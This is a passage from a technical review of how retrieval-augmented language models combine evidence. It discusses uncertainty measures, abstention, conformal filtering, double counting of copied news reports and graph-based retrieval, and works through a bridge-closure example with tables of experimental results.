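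They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of one, with larger sets meaning more uncertainty. In its simplest version, each option's score is one minus the probability the model gives it. The researchers compute the score of the correct option on a batch of questions with known answers, and find the threshold below which, say, 90% of those scores fall. For a new question, the set includes every option that scores no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2. A model that gives "closed" 0.79 and "open" 0.21 gets a set with both options, while a model that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 gets a set with only "closed".

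The table shows averages over the eight sets of questions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, except for Fusion-in-Decoder, which has its own older generator.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 46.4 | 2.89 |
| Plain RAG | 62.9 | 2.42 |
| Self-RAG | 60.9 | 2.51 |
| REPLUG | 61.5 | 3.37 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 31.3 | 3.61 |

More accurate methods generally had smaller sets, with a correlation of −0.76 across methods. The exception, REPLUG, was nearly as accurate as plain RAG, but its sets were larger than those of a model without any documents. REPLUG averages separate readings, so disagreement between passages stays in the final probabilities, whereas a model that reads the passages together can settle on one. Plain RAG's smaller sets are an advantage only if the model has a good reason for settling on that passage.

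Retrieval can also improve accuracy without reducing doubt. On health claims, plain RAG raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, but the average answer set went from 2.62 to 2.65 of the three possible answers. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones. On two of three question datasets, most methods became less accurate and their answer sets grew.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose models became more confident after reading irrelevant passages. The likely explanation is that conformal sets use known answers to correct for a model's mistakes, so a model that is wrong more often needs larger sets however sure it sounds. Set size is therefore a better measure of doubt than a stated percentage, but it requires a batch of similar questions with known answers, which a deployed system may not have. A reader also can't tell from the set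 why the answer is in doubt, since "closed or open" could result from an empty search or from two contradictory logs.

### Answering without sufficient context

Researchers at Google have studied how often models answer when the passages don't contain enough to justify an answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in it. Incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory contexts all count as insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), summarizing the work in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use the example of a question about which laboratory the "404" web page error is supposedly named after. A page that explains what the error means is highly relevant to this question but insufficient, because it does not mention a laboratory.

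Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge whether a context was sufficient to answer a question from the question and context alone, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient.

Adding documents made the models of the time decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o it fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is welcome, because the documents often contained the answer, but the wrong answers are worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Questions with insufficient documents may also be harder, which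 could explain part of the increase.

Sufficiency is a useful check, but it covers only some of the reasons for doubt. It treats conflicting evidence the same way as missing information, and it ignores reliability, so context may be sufficient even when the plausible answer it supports is false. If the retriever found only the three news items about the bridge, the context would be sufficient, although the press report is right only 70% of the time. Adding the road authority's log, the best evidence available, would make the context contradictory and therefore insufficient.

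The judge that Joren and colleagues used at answer time could miss the conflict. It splits a long context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if any piece is. If the log were in one piece and the news items in another, each piece would support a definite answer, so the judge would label the whole context sufficient.

### Separating belief from memory and belief from passages

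*ERA*, a training method published in April 2026, separately estimates the uncertainty that comes from the model's memory and from the retrieved passages. It adds two small output layers to a language model, one that uses only the question and one that uses the question and the passages. Each layer estimates which of four situations applies, defined by whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it.

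Each layer produces an amount of evidence e, zero or more, for each situation. The belief in a situation and the uncertainty u are

belief = e / S,  u = 4 / S,  where S is the total evidence plus 4

With no evidence, S is 4 and the uncertainty is 1. When the evidence totals 12, S is 16, the uncertainty is 0.25, and the remaining 0.75 is divided among the four situations in proportion to their evidence. A model can therefore have little belief in any of the four, which ordinary probabilities do not allow because they must add up to one.

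The method next merges the four beliefs into two, "supported" and "unsupported", depending on whether the passages contain the answer. It then computes a conflict score:

κ = memory(supported) × passages(unsupported) + memory(unsupported) × passages(supported)

Suppose the memory layer gives 0.1 to "supported", 0.7 to "unsupported" and 0.2 to uncertainty, while the passage layer gives 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. The conflict score is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.565. If the passages were uninformative and the passage layer gave 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the score would fall to 0.04, so the score distinguishes conflict from ignorance.

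Training gives more weight to examples with high conflict and informative passages, and the model learns either to answer or to reply "I don't know". The table compares this method's results for Llama-3.1-8B with those of three other ways of deciding when to answer. A question is answerable if the model knows the answer or the passages contain it. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and balances the quality of answers against the quality of refusals.

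| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly (%) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 28.2 | 77.5 | 0.451 |
| Agreement among samples | 38.6 | 55.9 | 0.438 |
| Training to abstain, without evidence scores | 49.0 | 59.6 | 0.524 |
| *ERA* | 53.7 | 75.9 | 0.604 |

The gain over ordinary abstention training is solid, and the separate memory layer contributed to it, because removing that layer made refusals less accurate. But the method represents less than its description suggests. The conflict score compares beliefs about whether an answer has support, not the answers themselves. If both layers put most of their belief on "supported", the score stays low even when the model remembers one answer and the passages contain another. The passages also count as a single block, so the contradiction between the log and the news items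 would not affect the score. The user still receives only an answer or "I don't know".

### Conformal filtering and its guarantee

Conformal prediction can also filter the passages that reach the generator. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, cut documents into snippets of about 500 characters and scored each against the question, with lower scores for closer matches. They took n snippets already labelled relevant and set the threshold at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of their scores, where α is the acceptable rate of losing relevant snippets. With 99 labelled snippets and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The system drops every new snippet that scores above the threshold.

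This guarantees that the filter keeps a relevant snippet with a probability of at least 1 − α, and it did so in tests on two collections. Keeping the top 30 snippets per question, a common shortcut, retained only 76% of the relevant ones. On a collection of news questions, filtering at α = 0.05 removed 22% of the text and raised a score for factual quality from 0.69 to 0.72. At α = 0.2, the filter removed 53% of the text, and the score of 0.68 was statistically no different from the original.

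The guarantee is narrower than the word suggests:

- It concerns relevance, so it offers no protection against false passages.
- It applies only to snippets the retriever has already found.
- "Relevant" means what the labels say it means, and here a language model, Llama 3.3, wrote them. People checked a tenth.
- The new snippets must resemble the labelled ones, in the sense that a shuffled mixture of the two would look no different. A change of topic can break this condition.
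- It is an average over all relevant snippets. If a fifth of them were terse official logs, a filter could drop half the logs, keep everything else, and still retain 90%.

The guarantee also does not cover a whole set of passages. At α = 0.1, each of the four passages about the bridge has at least a 90% chance of being kept, but the chance of keeping all four could be as low as 60%. The guarantee does not make the final answer 90% likely to be correct either.

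The guarantee covers the share of correct passages that the filter keeps, which is easy to confuse with the share of kept passages that are correct. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter and describes it as ensuring that a passage above the threshold has a 1 − α chance of coming from the right source. But that threshold is also based on the scores of correct passages, so it controls only the first share. If a search returns 10 relevant passages and 90 irrelevant ones, and the filter keeps 9 of the relevant ones and 41 of the others, it has met a 90% target although only 18% of what it kept is relevant.

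Their experiments show when the method fails. The target was for 90% of questions to retain at least one trusted passage, but on two sets of financial questions only 61.4% and 75.8% did, because the keyword retriever often failed to put the right passage in its top ten. Filtering then lowered the share of answers that a language model judged consistent with the reference, from 65.3% to 49.7% on one set and from 59.7% to 49.5% on the other. Where retrieval worked well, filtering helped by as much as 6.5 points.

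Geissler and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict whether an answer was consistent from the generator's attention to each passage. Its AUROC reached 0.77 on the question types it had trained on and fell by up to 16 points on others. A version that included attention to the question and system instructions scored higher, up to 0.82, but they advise against using it because it may have learned which subjects tend to produce errors. That is good advice for a system meant to explain its confidence, though a warning based on the subject may still help someone decide whether to trust an answer.

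### The cost of abstaining

A system can avoid almost every error by refusing to answer. In the *ERA* experiments with Qwen3-8B, a strict threshold on the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true made every answer it gave correct, but the model answered only 1.4% of the answerable questions. Even *ERA* refuses too often, and with Llama, about half of its refusals were on questions the model could have answered from its own knowledge or the retrieved passages.

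Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would also be a mistake. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, partly from memory and partly by combining memory with fragments in the documents. They therefore trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence, with an adjustable threshold for answering. At some thresholds, this improved Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, by more than 10% over using confidence alone. On Musique, adding the label did not improve accuracy. *EvidentialRAG* has a similar setting for how much conflict to keep as uncertainty, and recommends higher values for safety-critical uses.

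The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −c. The system should answer when the probability of being correct is above c / (1 + c). For the bridge, where that probability is 0.79, the system should answer if c is 3, which puts the threshold at 0.75, but refuse if c is 4, which puts it at 0.80. Small errors in the probability can therefore change the decision, and with an ECE of 0.4 the decision would be close to arbitrary.

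A wrong answer also has different consequences for a haulier planning a detour than for one contesting a fine, and the system usually does not know what they are. If it reported a closure as likely, at about 79%, and explained that an official log conflicts with one unchecked press report, each haulier could decide how much certainty they need before acting.

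## Support from several sources: corroboration, copies and double counting

The 79% figure for a closed bridge depends on counting the three news items as one report. If they count as three separate reports, the same evidence favours an open bridge. How much a further report should add depends on whether its errors are related to those of the reports already counted.

### Adding independent reports

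For two reports taken together, the likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving both if the bridge was closed, divided by the probability of receiving both if it was open. The reports are independent, in the sense needed here, if a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other no more likely. The probability of receiving both is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add:

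posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + Σ sᵢ · ln(rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ))

Here rᵢ is the reliability of report i, and sᵢ is +1 if the report supports "yes" and −1 if it supports "no". Independent sources will still usually agree because they describe the same bridge, but their mistakes have separate causes.

If each of the three newsrooms had sent its own reporter, and each reporter were independently right 70% of the time, then with a prior of one half the odds of a closure would be 9 × (3/7)³ = 243/343, a probability of 243/586, or about 0.41. The three reports would together outweigh one log that is right 90% of the time, because their natural log-odds add up to 3 × 0.847 ≈ 2.54, compared with 2.20 for the log.

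In fact, the newsrooms copied one press report. The copies would have appeared whether the report was right or wrong, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The odds are therefore 9 × 3/7 = 27/7, which is a probability of 27/34, the 0.79 found earlier. Treating the copies as independent, an error known as double counting, lowers the probability by 38 percentage points and reverses the answer.

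### Reports that share some of their errors

Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. For example, three newsrooms might all start from the same press report, and each might then phone a different lorry driver. A standard formula gives the effective number of sources, meaning the number of independent reports that would be worth as much as the k reports available:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

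The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If k measurements have the same error variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. An average of n independent measurements has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent measurements, n = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. With three reports and ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 3/1.6 = 1.875. Adding more reports with the same correlation can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 3.33 here.

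The formula is exact for measurements with normally distributed errors and approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for three agreeing yes-or-no reports. The table applies both the formula and their calculation to the bridge, assuming each news item is right 70% of the time. In the table, ρ is the correlation between the news items' errors.

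| Correlation | Effective number (formula) | Probability of a closure | Effective number (exact) | Probability of a closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the value of the extra reports. Under the formula, the news items outweigh the log only if the correlation is below about 0.08.

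### An experiment with exact answers

Researchers can measure double counting precisely only if they know the correct probability. Shao and colleagues therefore generated small artificial worlds, each with a hidden state of 0 or 1. The prior probability of state 1 was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Each world had two independent sources, and each source had a private reading of the state that was correct with probability a. Each source issued three reports, and each report flipped the reading with probability e.

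Every single report was right 65% of the time, but the researchers varied how errors arose. The dependence δ is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source, and it took four values:

| Dependence δ | Source's reading correct (a) | Report flips the reading (e) | Exact worth of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.70 |
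| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.27 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 |

The last column is in units of one independent report. At δ = 0, each report's errors arise separately, so three reports from one source are as good as one from each of three sources. At δ = 1, the three reports are copies of a single reading, which may be wrong.

A program computes the exact posterior by summing the probability of the six visible reports over every combination of source readings, once for each state, and then applying Bayes' theorem. Suppose δ is 0.3, the prior is 0.5, one source reports 1 three times, and the other reports 1 twice and 0 once. The first source's three matching reports count as 1.70 independent reports, and the second source's three count as exactly one. Each independent report adds ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 to the log-odds, so the total is 2.70 × 0.62 = 1.67, a probability of 0.84. Treating all six reports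 as independent would give 0.92.

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 worlds, 744 for each level of dependence, to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Opus and Sol ran at low reasoning effort, and the other two ran with reasoning switched off. Each model had to give the probability that the state was 1, and its error was the squared distance between that number and the exact posterior. There were four versions of the prompt:

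- a plain version, with the six reports listed in order of arrival
- a grouped version, with the same lines arranged under a heading for each source
- a count-once version, with an added instruction to use only each source's earliest report, treat it as correct with probability 0.65 and ignore the rest
- a version with a note that copies add nothing, that the stated process determines what other reports from one source add, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting.

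All four versions gave the prior, the process that generated the reports, and the values of a, e and δ, and labelled each report with its source.

### Why counting each source once made the best models worse

With the plain prompt, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 2,974 of the 2,976 worlds and Sol in 2,975, which left little room for an instruction to improve their answers. Both followed the count-once rule exactly in every world. The table gives the average squared error at zero dependence and the change the instruction made at full dependence.

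| Model | Plain prompt, δ = 0 | Count once, δ = 0 | Change from counting once, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0000 | 0.0441 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0000 | 0.0441 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | −0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0789 | 0.0648 | −0.0029 |

At zero dependence (δ = 0), reports with the same source label err independently, so the labels are misleading. All six reports deserve full weight, but the instruction makes the model ignore four of them. In the example with five reports of 1 and one report of 0, the exact posterior is 0.92, while the count-once answer is 0.78 if the earliest report from each source is a 1. An error of 0.0441 corresponds to a typical gap of about 21 percentage points.

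Whether a model follows an instruction is a poor guide to whether the instruction helps it. At full dependence, the rule gives the exact answer, so following it did not worsen Opus's or Sol's results. Haiku, which gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence, improved by 0.0302 at full dependence. Luna mostly repeated the prior. It improved at zero dependence although it matched the rule in only 165 of 744 worlds, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior. Its small improvement at full dependence could be due to chance.

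The note about avoiding over-counting and under-counting was safer. It barely changed the accuracy of any of the four models at any level of dependence (the largest loss was 0.0002), although Haiku and Luna gained more from the count-once rule where that rule helped.

According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar side effect. Telling models where documents came from could reduce the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

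### What the plain prompt shows about flat context

The plain prompt was laid out as flat context, yet Opus and Sol combined the lines almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that a model can add log-odds, discount dependent reports and account for a prior from text alone, so implicit aggregation doesn't have to be crude. The result also weakens any argument that a neural network needs software to do the arithmetic in order to apply a fusion rule.

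However, the prompt gave the reliability, correlation and origin of every line, which retrieved passages usually leave out. In a follow-up on 998 worlds, Shao and colleagues withheld a, e and δ and described the dependence only as one of four verbal levels. Opus then came within 0.001 of the full-information posterior in 319 worlds and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 when the prompt gave the numbers. Some loss was unavoidable because the exact answer requires the withheld information. The models still gave agreeing reports less weight when the dependence was higher. Shao and colleagues ran the follow-up later, and partly through a different service, so the change in prompt may not explain the whole difference.

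When a different answer instruction told models not to show their reasoning, Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact posterior fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The same model may therefore weigh evidence less accurately in a RAG system that asks for a short answer without working.

Grouping the reports by source made almost no difference. Shao and colleagues preregistered a test of whether grouping helps more at full dependence than at zero dependence, as it should if headings help a model discount related reports. The difference in gain, averaged over the four models, was 0.0004 (95% interval −0.0023 to 0.0031). Opus and Sol had no error for grouping to reduce, and the plain prompt already named the source of each report, so grouping only saved the models from collecting each source's reports themselves. At δ = 0.3, it made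 Haiku slightly worse and Luna slightly better. The test does not show whether grouping helps when the passages do not name their common source.

### Copies in the news

Outside such experiments, copying is common and mostly unlabelled. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. Their detector links two articles from different outlets if at least about 60% of the five-word sequences found in either article appear in both. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy in another outlet. The share in the full collection is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of it and many copies' partners were missing.

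Metales and colleagues classified 150 of the linked pairs. Of these, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 were articles shared between publications with the same owner, 22 were licensed content, 8 were press releases, and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login notices. Removing that text before the comparison raised the share of correct links to 97% and left the overall figure unchanged at 18.9%.

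They then tested whether four language models treat copies as confirmation. The models judged claims about invented people from short reports by invented outlets. The table shows the percentage of false claims each model accepted. The note told the model that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Ten reprints | Three reprints and the note | Three different wordings |
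|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6 | 71 | 44 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21 | 90 | 50 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 0 | 100 |

The models had no way of knowing which claims were false, so accepting one isn't a mistake in itself. But their acceptance rate should not change when three reprints replace a single report. It rose by 65 and 69 percentage points for the two small models, and the note had no significant effect on either. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was small enough to be due to chance. With the note, Gemini rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report. The note seems to have worked as a general warning rather than as information about the number of sources. All four models are small or more than a year old,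 so newer models may do better.

A similar problem appears in medicine, where two papers often report the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asked models which of two reports came from a trial already in evidence and, in a separate conversation, what the evidence showed overall. Shao and colleagues summarise the result as models failing to use what they recognised. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that a model can identify the better observer and still ignore the difference.

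### What each remedy discards

A system can instead deal with copies before the model reads them. Shao and colleagues calculated the error of several fixed rules in their artificial worlds, without querying a model. The table gives each rule's average squared distance from the exact posterior.

| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
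| Remove reports with identical text | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |
| Keep the earliest report from each source | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Keep the majority view of each source | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Discount each report by its overlap | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

Removing identical text discards repeated wording, which is only loosely connected to repeated evidence. In half of the worlds, every report used the same sentence, so the rule also deleted the agreement between the two independent sources. In the other half, the sentences differed and the rule deleted nothing. In the bridge example, the rule gives 0.79 if the newspapers reprinted the press report word for word, but 0.41 if each rewrote it.

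Keeping one representative per source removes all double counting within a source, but it also discards whatever the other reports add, such as what each newsroom learned from its own lorry driver. The choice of representative also matters, because the earliest report may contain a garbled version of the source's reading. A majority vote uses all three reports to recover the reading. Its error was less than half that of the earliest-report rule at δ = 0, and about a tenth of it at δ = 0.6.

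Discounting keeps every report but gives it less weight the more it overlaps with the others. Shao and colleagues adapted their discount from *Consensus Is Not Evidence* (2026), an anonymous conference submission on groups of AI agents whose retrieved documents partly overlap. The weight is 1 / (1 + 2o), where o is the report's total overlap with the others. Each of three reports from one source overlaps fully with two others, so o is 2 and the weight is 1/5. Together they count as 0.6 of a report, which is too little even for a single source. In the bridge example, this rule gives the news items 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 and raises the probability of a closure to 0.84, which is too high. The test is a little unfair to the original method, because the reports here share a source rather than some of their documents. A discount based on the effective number of sources would avoid this error, but it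 requires an estimate of ρ.

No rule is best at every level of dependence, and computing the exact posterior requires knowing δ. If the dependence is unknown, the majority rule looks like the best default because its largest error is 0.0188, compared with 0.0296 for counting everything. But this ranking comes from worlds with two sources, three reports each and a known source for every report.

Unlike the artificial reports, real passages also differ in content. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, examined how small open models respond when software groups passages by source. Four 40-word extracts from one document, shown as a single record, moved the models towards the document's side by 3 to 30 percentage points more than one extract alone. A system that keeps one extract per source would lose the complementary content of the others.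 Showing the same 160 words as four records instead of one added another 10 to 33 points. Merging extracts from four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

The proposed solution removes exact copies within each group, keeps the complementary passages, and limits how much each group can contribute. This preserves more than keeping a single representative of each group. However, the limit applies to the input and does not guarantee how the model will respond. Splitting or merging records had a smaller effect, at most about 13 points, when the layout had the same number of slots in both versions. In another test, splitting rewritten marketing text from one source into four records raised its influence on three models and lowered it on a fourth, Mistral-7B. Changing the order of the records could also reverse the effect. None of these experiments measured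 whether the answers became more accurate.

Metales and colleagues tested a system in which one language model judges news claims before another learns them. They inserted the claims into real articles, with ten copies of some false claims, and showed the judge one report from each group of copies that a detector found. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9%, but this overstates the benefit because the detector had itself selected the groups of copied articles. In a fairer test, using false claims in articles that a language model had reworded, acceptance fell from 67% to 14%. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims too.

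A rule that simply required two independent sources worked badly. The copy detector catches 92% of lightly edited copies, but with ten copies the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%, and one missed copy is counted as a second source. The rule also rejects any true story that only one outlet has reported.

### Detecting a shared origin that no passage mentions

All the remedies except removing identical text assume that the system knows which passages share an origin. If the passages don't state their origin, the system has to infer it, and there is a limit to how well it can do so. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this using two reports that agree and have the same known reliability, say 0.7. With a prior of one half, the posterior is 0.7 if the reports are copies and 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84 if they are independent. The reports look the same in both cases,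 so any rule that uses only the reports and their reliability must be wrong in at least one of them.

In their study of record grouping, Liu and colleagues state that a program can always recover the correct grouping from any text if and only if no two possible histories produce the same text with different groupings. Real articles contain far more than a yes or a no, and their details often reveal where they came from.

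Shared wording is the most obvious sign of copying, but it fails when the copier rewrites the text. The first detector Metales and colleagues used linked none of 200 articles rewritten by phi4, and none of those rewritten by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Their second detector measures new information instead. It extracts names, dates, numbers and quotations from both articles, and flags the later one as a copy if fewer than 40% of its items are new. Independent reporting usually adds another witness or figure, while a rewrite mostly keeps the original ones. The detector caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs that people had judged independent. When phi4 added invented details to its rewrites, the detection rate fell to 68–74%. Among 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, it detected only 17%, because journalists add material of their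 own. Simple overlap in wording worked better on those pairs, since some kept long passages of the original. The detector also cannot distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", because both contain the same names.

Some useful evidence of copying lies outside the article. Metales and colleagues list agency credits, the ownership of outlets, publication times, and shared errors or quotations. An ownership register could link outlets that share articles, and many similar stories published within a few hours suggest a common release. A RAG system would have to collect these data and store them with each passage, because retrieval methods that store only the text and its vector lose them.

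Shared errors are especially strong evidence of copying. Suppose the press report gives the bridge the wrong reference number, a mistake an independent reporter would make one time in 200. A copy would repeat the number, so finding it in a news item multiplies the odds of copying by 200. Agreement that lorries could cross is much weaker evidence. Two independent reports that are each right 70% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so agreement multiplies the odds of copying by only 1/0.58 ≈ 1.7. These clues can still fail when sources coordinate on a false claim without copying each other's text. None of the detectors that Metales and colleagues tested reduced acceptance of such claims by much.

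A system doesn't have to be certain about copying to benefit from suspecting it. Let c be the probability, before the system reads what the three news items report, that they share one origin, and suppose they are otherwise independent. The likelihood ratio in favour of an open bridge is then

[0.7c + 0.343(1 − c)] / [0.3c + 0.027(1 − c)]

where 0.343 is 0.7³ and 0.027 is 0.3³. If c is 0.5, the ratio is 3.2, and with the log's odds of 9 to 1 the probability of a closure is 0.74. The log and the news items balance at c = 1/21, or just under 5%. Given how much news is copied, a system that knows nothing about these three items should probably start with a higher figure than that. It should therefore conclude that the bridge was more likely closed than open, even if it never finds the press report.

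## Structured evidence: claims, relations and explicit fusion

Systems from 2025 and 2026 that build structured evidence use four main forms, which differ in what they record and in whether a formula or the generator determines the conclusion.

| Form | What it records | What draws the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claim table | For each passage, its claim, the answer the claim backs and a strength | Usually a formula |
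| Knowledge graph | People, places and things, and the relations between them | The generator, after reading part of the graph |
| Sentence map | Which sentences support or contradict one another | The generator, after reading groups of linked sentences |
| Argument graph | Which passages support or attack a claim and one another | A formula |

A complete claim table for the bridge would look like this:

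| Passage | Claim | Answer | Reliability | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road authority's log | The bridge was closed to lorries | Yes | 0.9 | The authority's own record |
| News item 1 | Lorries could cross | No | 0.7 | Press report |
| News item 2 | Lorries could cross | No | 0.7 | Press report |
| News item 3 | Lorries could cross | No | 0.7 | Press report |

A short program could use the last two columns to count the press report once and reach the 79% probability of a closure. Without them, it has only one "yes" and three "no"s. Those columns are the hardest to fill in, and none of the systems below gives less weight to reports that share an origin.

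### Knowledge graphs and GraphRAG

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of two things and the relation between them, such as (bridge, closed to, lorries). GraphRAG is the general name for RAG systems that retrieve from a graph or use one to find text. When no graph exists, a language model usually builds one by extracting triples from the documents. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, distinguish four designs:

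- Triple-based systems find the things named in the question, follow their links and give the generator the triples, with or without the source text.
- Community-based systems, such as Microsoft's GraphRAG, also group closely linked things into "communities" and have a language model summarise each one. A local search fetches details about the things in the question, and a global search fetches only the high-level summaries.
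- Text-centred systems, such as HippoRAG2, use the graph only to find original passages.
- Hierarchical systems, such as RAPTOR, skip the triples. They cluster the passages and summarise the clusters in layers.

A graph of this kind shows clearly what the documents mention and how those things are connected. It would help with the earlier wind example, where one passage gives the closure rule and another reports the gusts. It helps less when reports conflict. The triple (bridge, closed to, lorries) does not include who reported the closure or how often they are right, and the graph can also contain (bridge, open to, lorries) with no link marking the contradiction.

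When a language model summarises a community that contains both the log and the news items, it may also settle or blur the conflict between them before anyone asks about the bridge. This is implicit aggregation at an earlier stage, and a generator that reads only the summary cannot undo it.

### Tests of graph-based against plain RAG

Han and colleagues compared these designs with plain RAG using the same passage length, retrieval budget and generator. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. Most questions in Natural Questions require a single fact, while those in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require several. The first two columns show word overlap with a reference answer, and the last two show accuracy. The last column covers the MultiHop-RAG questions that the documents cannot answer, where the correct reply is that there isn't enough information.

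| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 98.7 |
| Communities, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Communities, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 85.7 |

Graphs helped a little on questions that required several facts and hurt a little on those that required one. The gain was largest on questions about time, where local search over communities raised accuracy from 30.7% to 50.6%. Triples alone did badly mainly because extraction loses information; only about 65.5% of the answers to Natural Questions appeared in the graph.

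The last column matters most for evidence-based answers. Global search answered only 19.3% of the unanswerable questions correctly, probably because broad summaries nearly always contain something that looks like an answer. With local search and Llama-3.1-70B as the generator, building the graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini raised overall accuracy from 71.2% to 75.1% but lowered accuracy on unanswerable questions from 88.7% to 81.1%, compared with 91.4% for plain RAG.

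*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark, found similar results when it tested seven graph systems on old novels and medical guidelines with GPT-4o-mini. On the novels, plain RAG with a reranker scored 60.9% on simple facts, and the best graph system scored 60.1%. On questions that link several facts, plain RAG scored 42.9% and the best graph system scored 53.4%. On the medical texts, the best graph system's lead on linked facts was smaller, at 62.0% to 58.6%, and four of the seven graph systems did worse than plain RAG. These comparisons also favor the graph systems because the best of the seven was picked after the test, while a user has to choose one in advance.

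Using graphs also takes more time and tokens. For MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare plain RAG and between 5,560 and 7,702 seconds to build the graphs. On a set of very long documents, HippoRAG2 used 220.6 million tokens in total, against 32.9 million for plain RAG. Prompts can also be longer. On the novels, they averaged 879 tokens for plain RAG, 1,008 for HippoRAG2 and 331,375 for Microsoft's global search.

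Earlier reports of larger gains relied partly on a language model choosing the better of two summaries. When Han and colleagues reversed the order of the summaries, GPT-4o's preferences changed substantially and sometimes flipped. The order affected the newer GPT-5.4 less, but still affected it.

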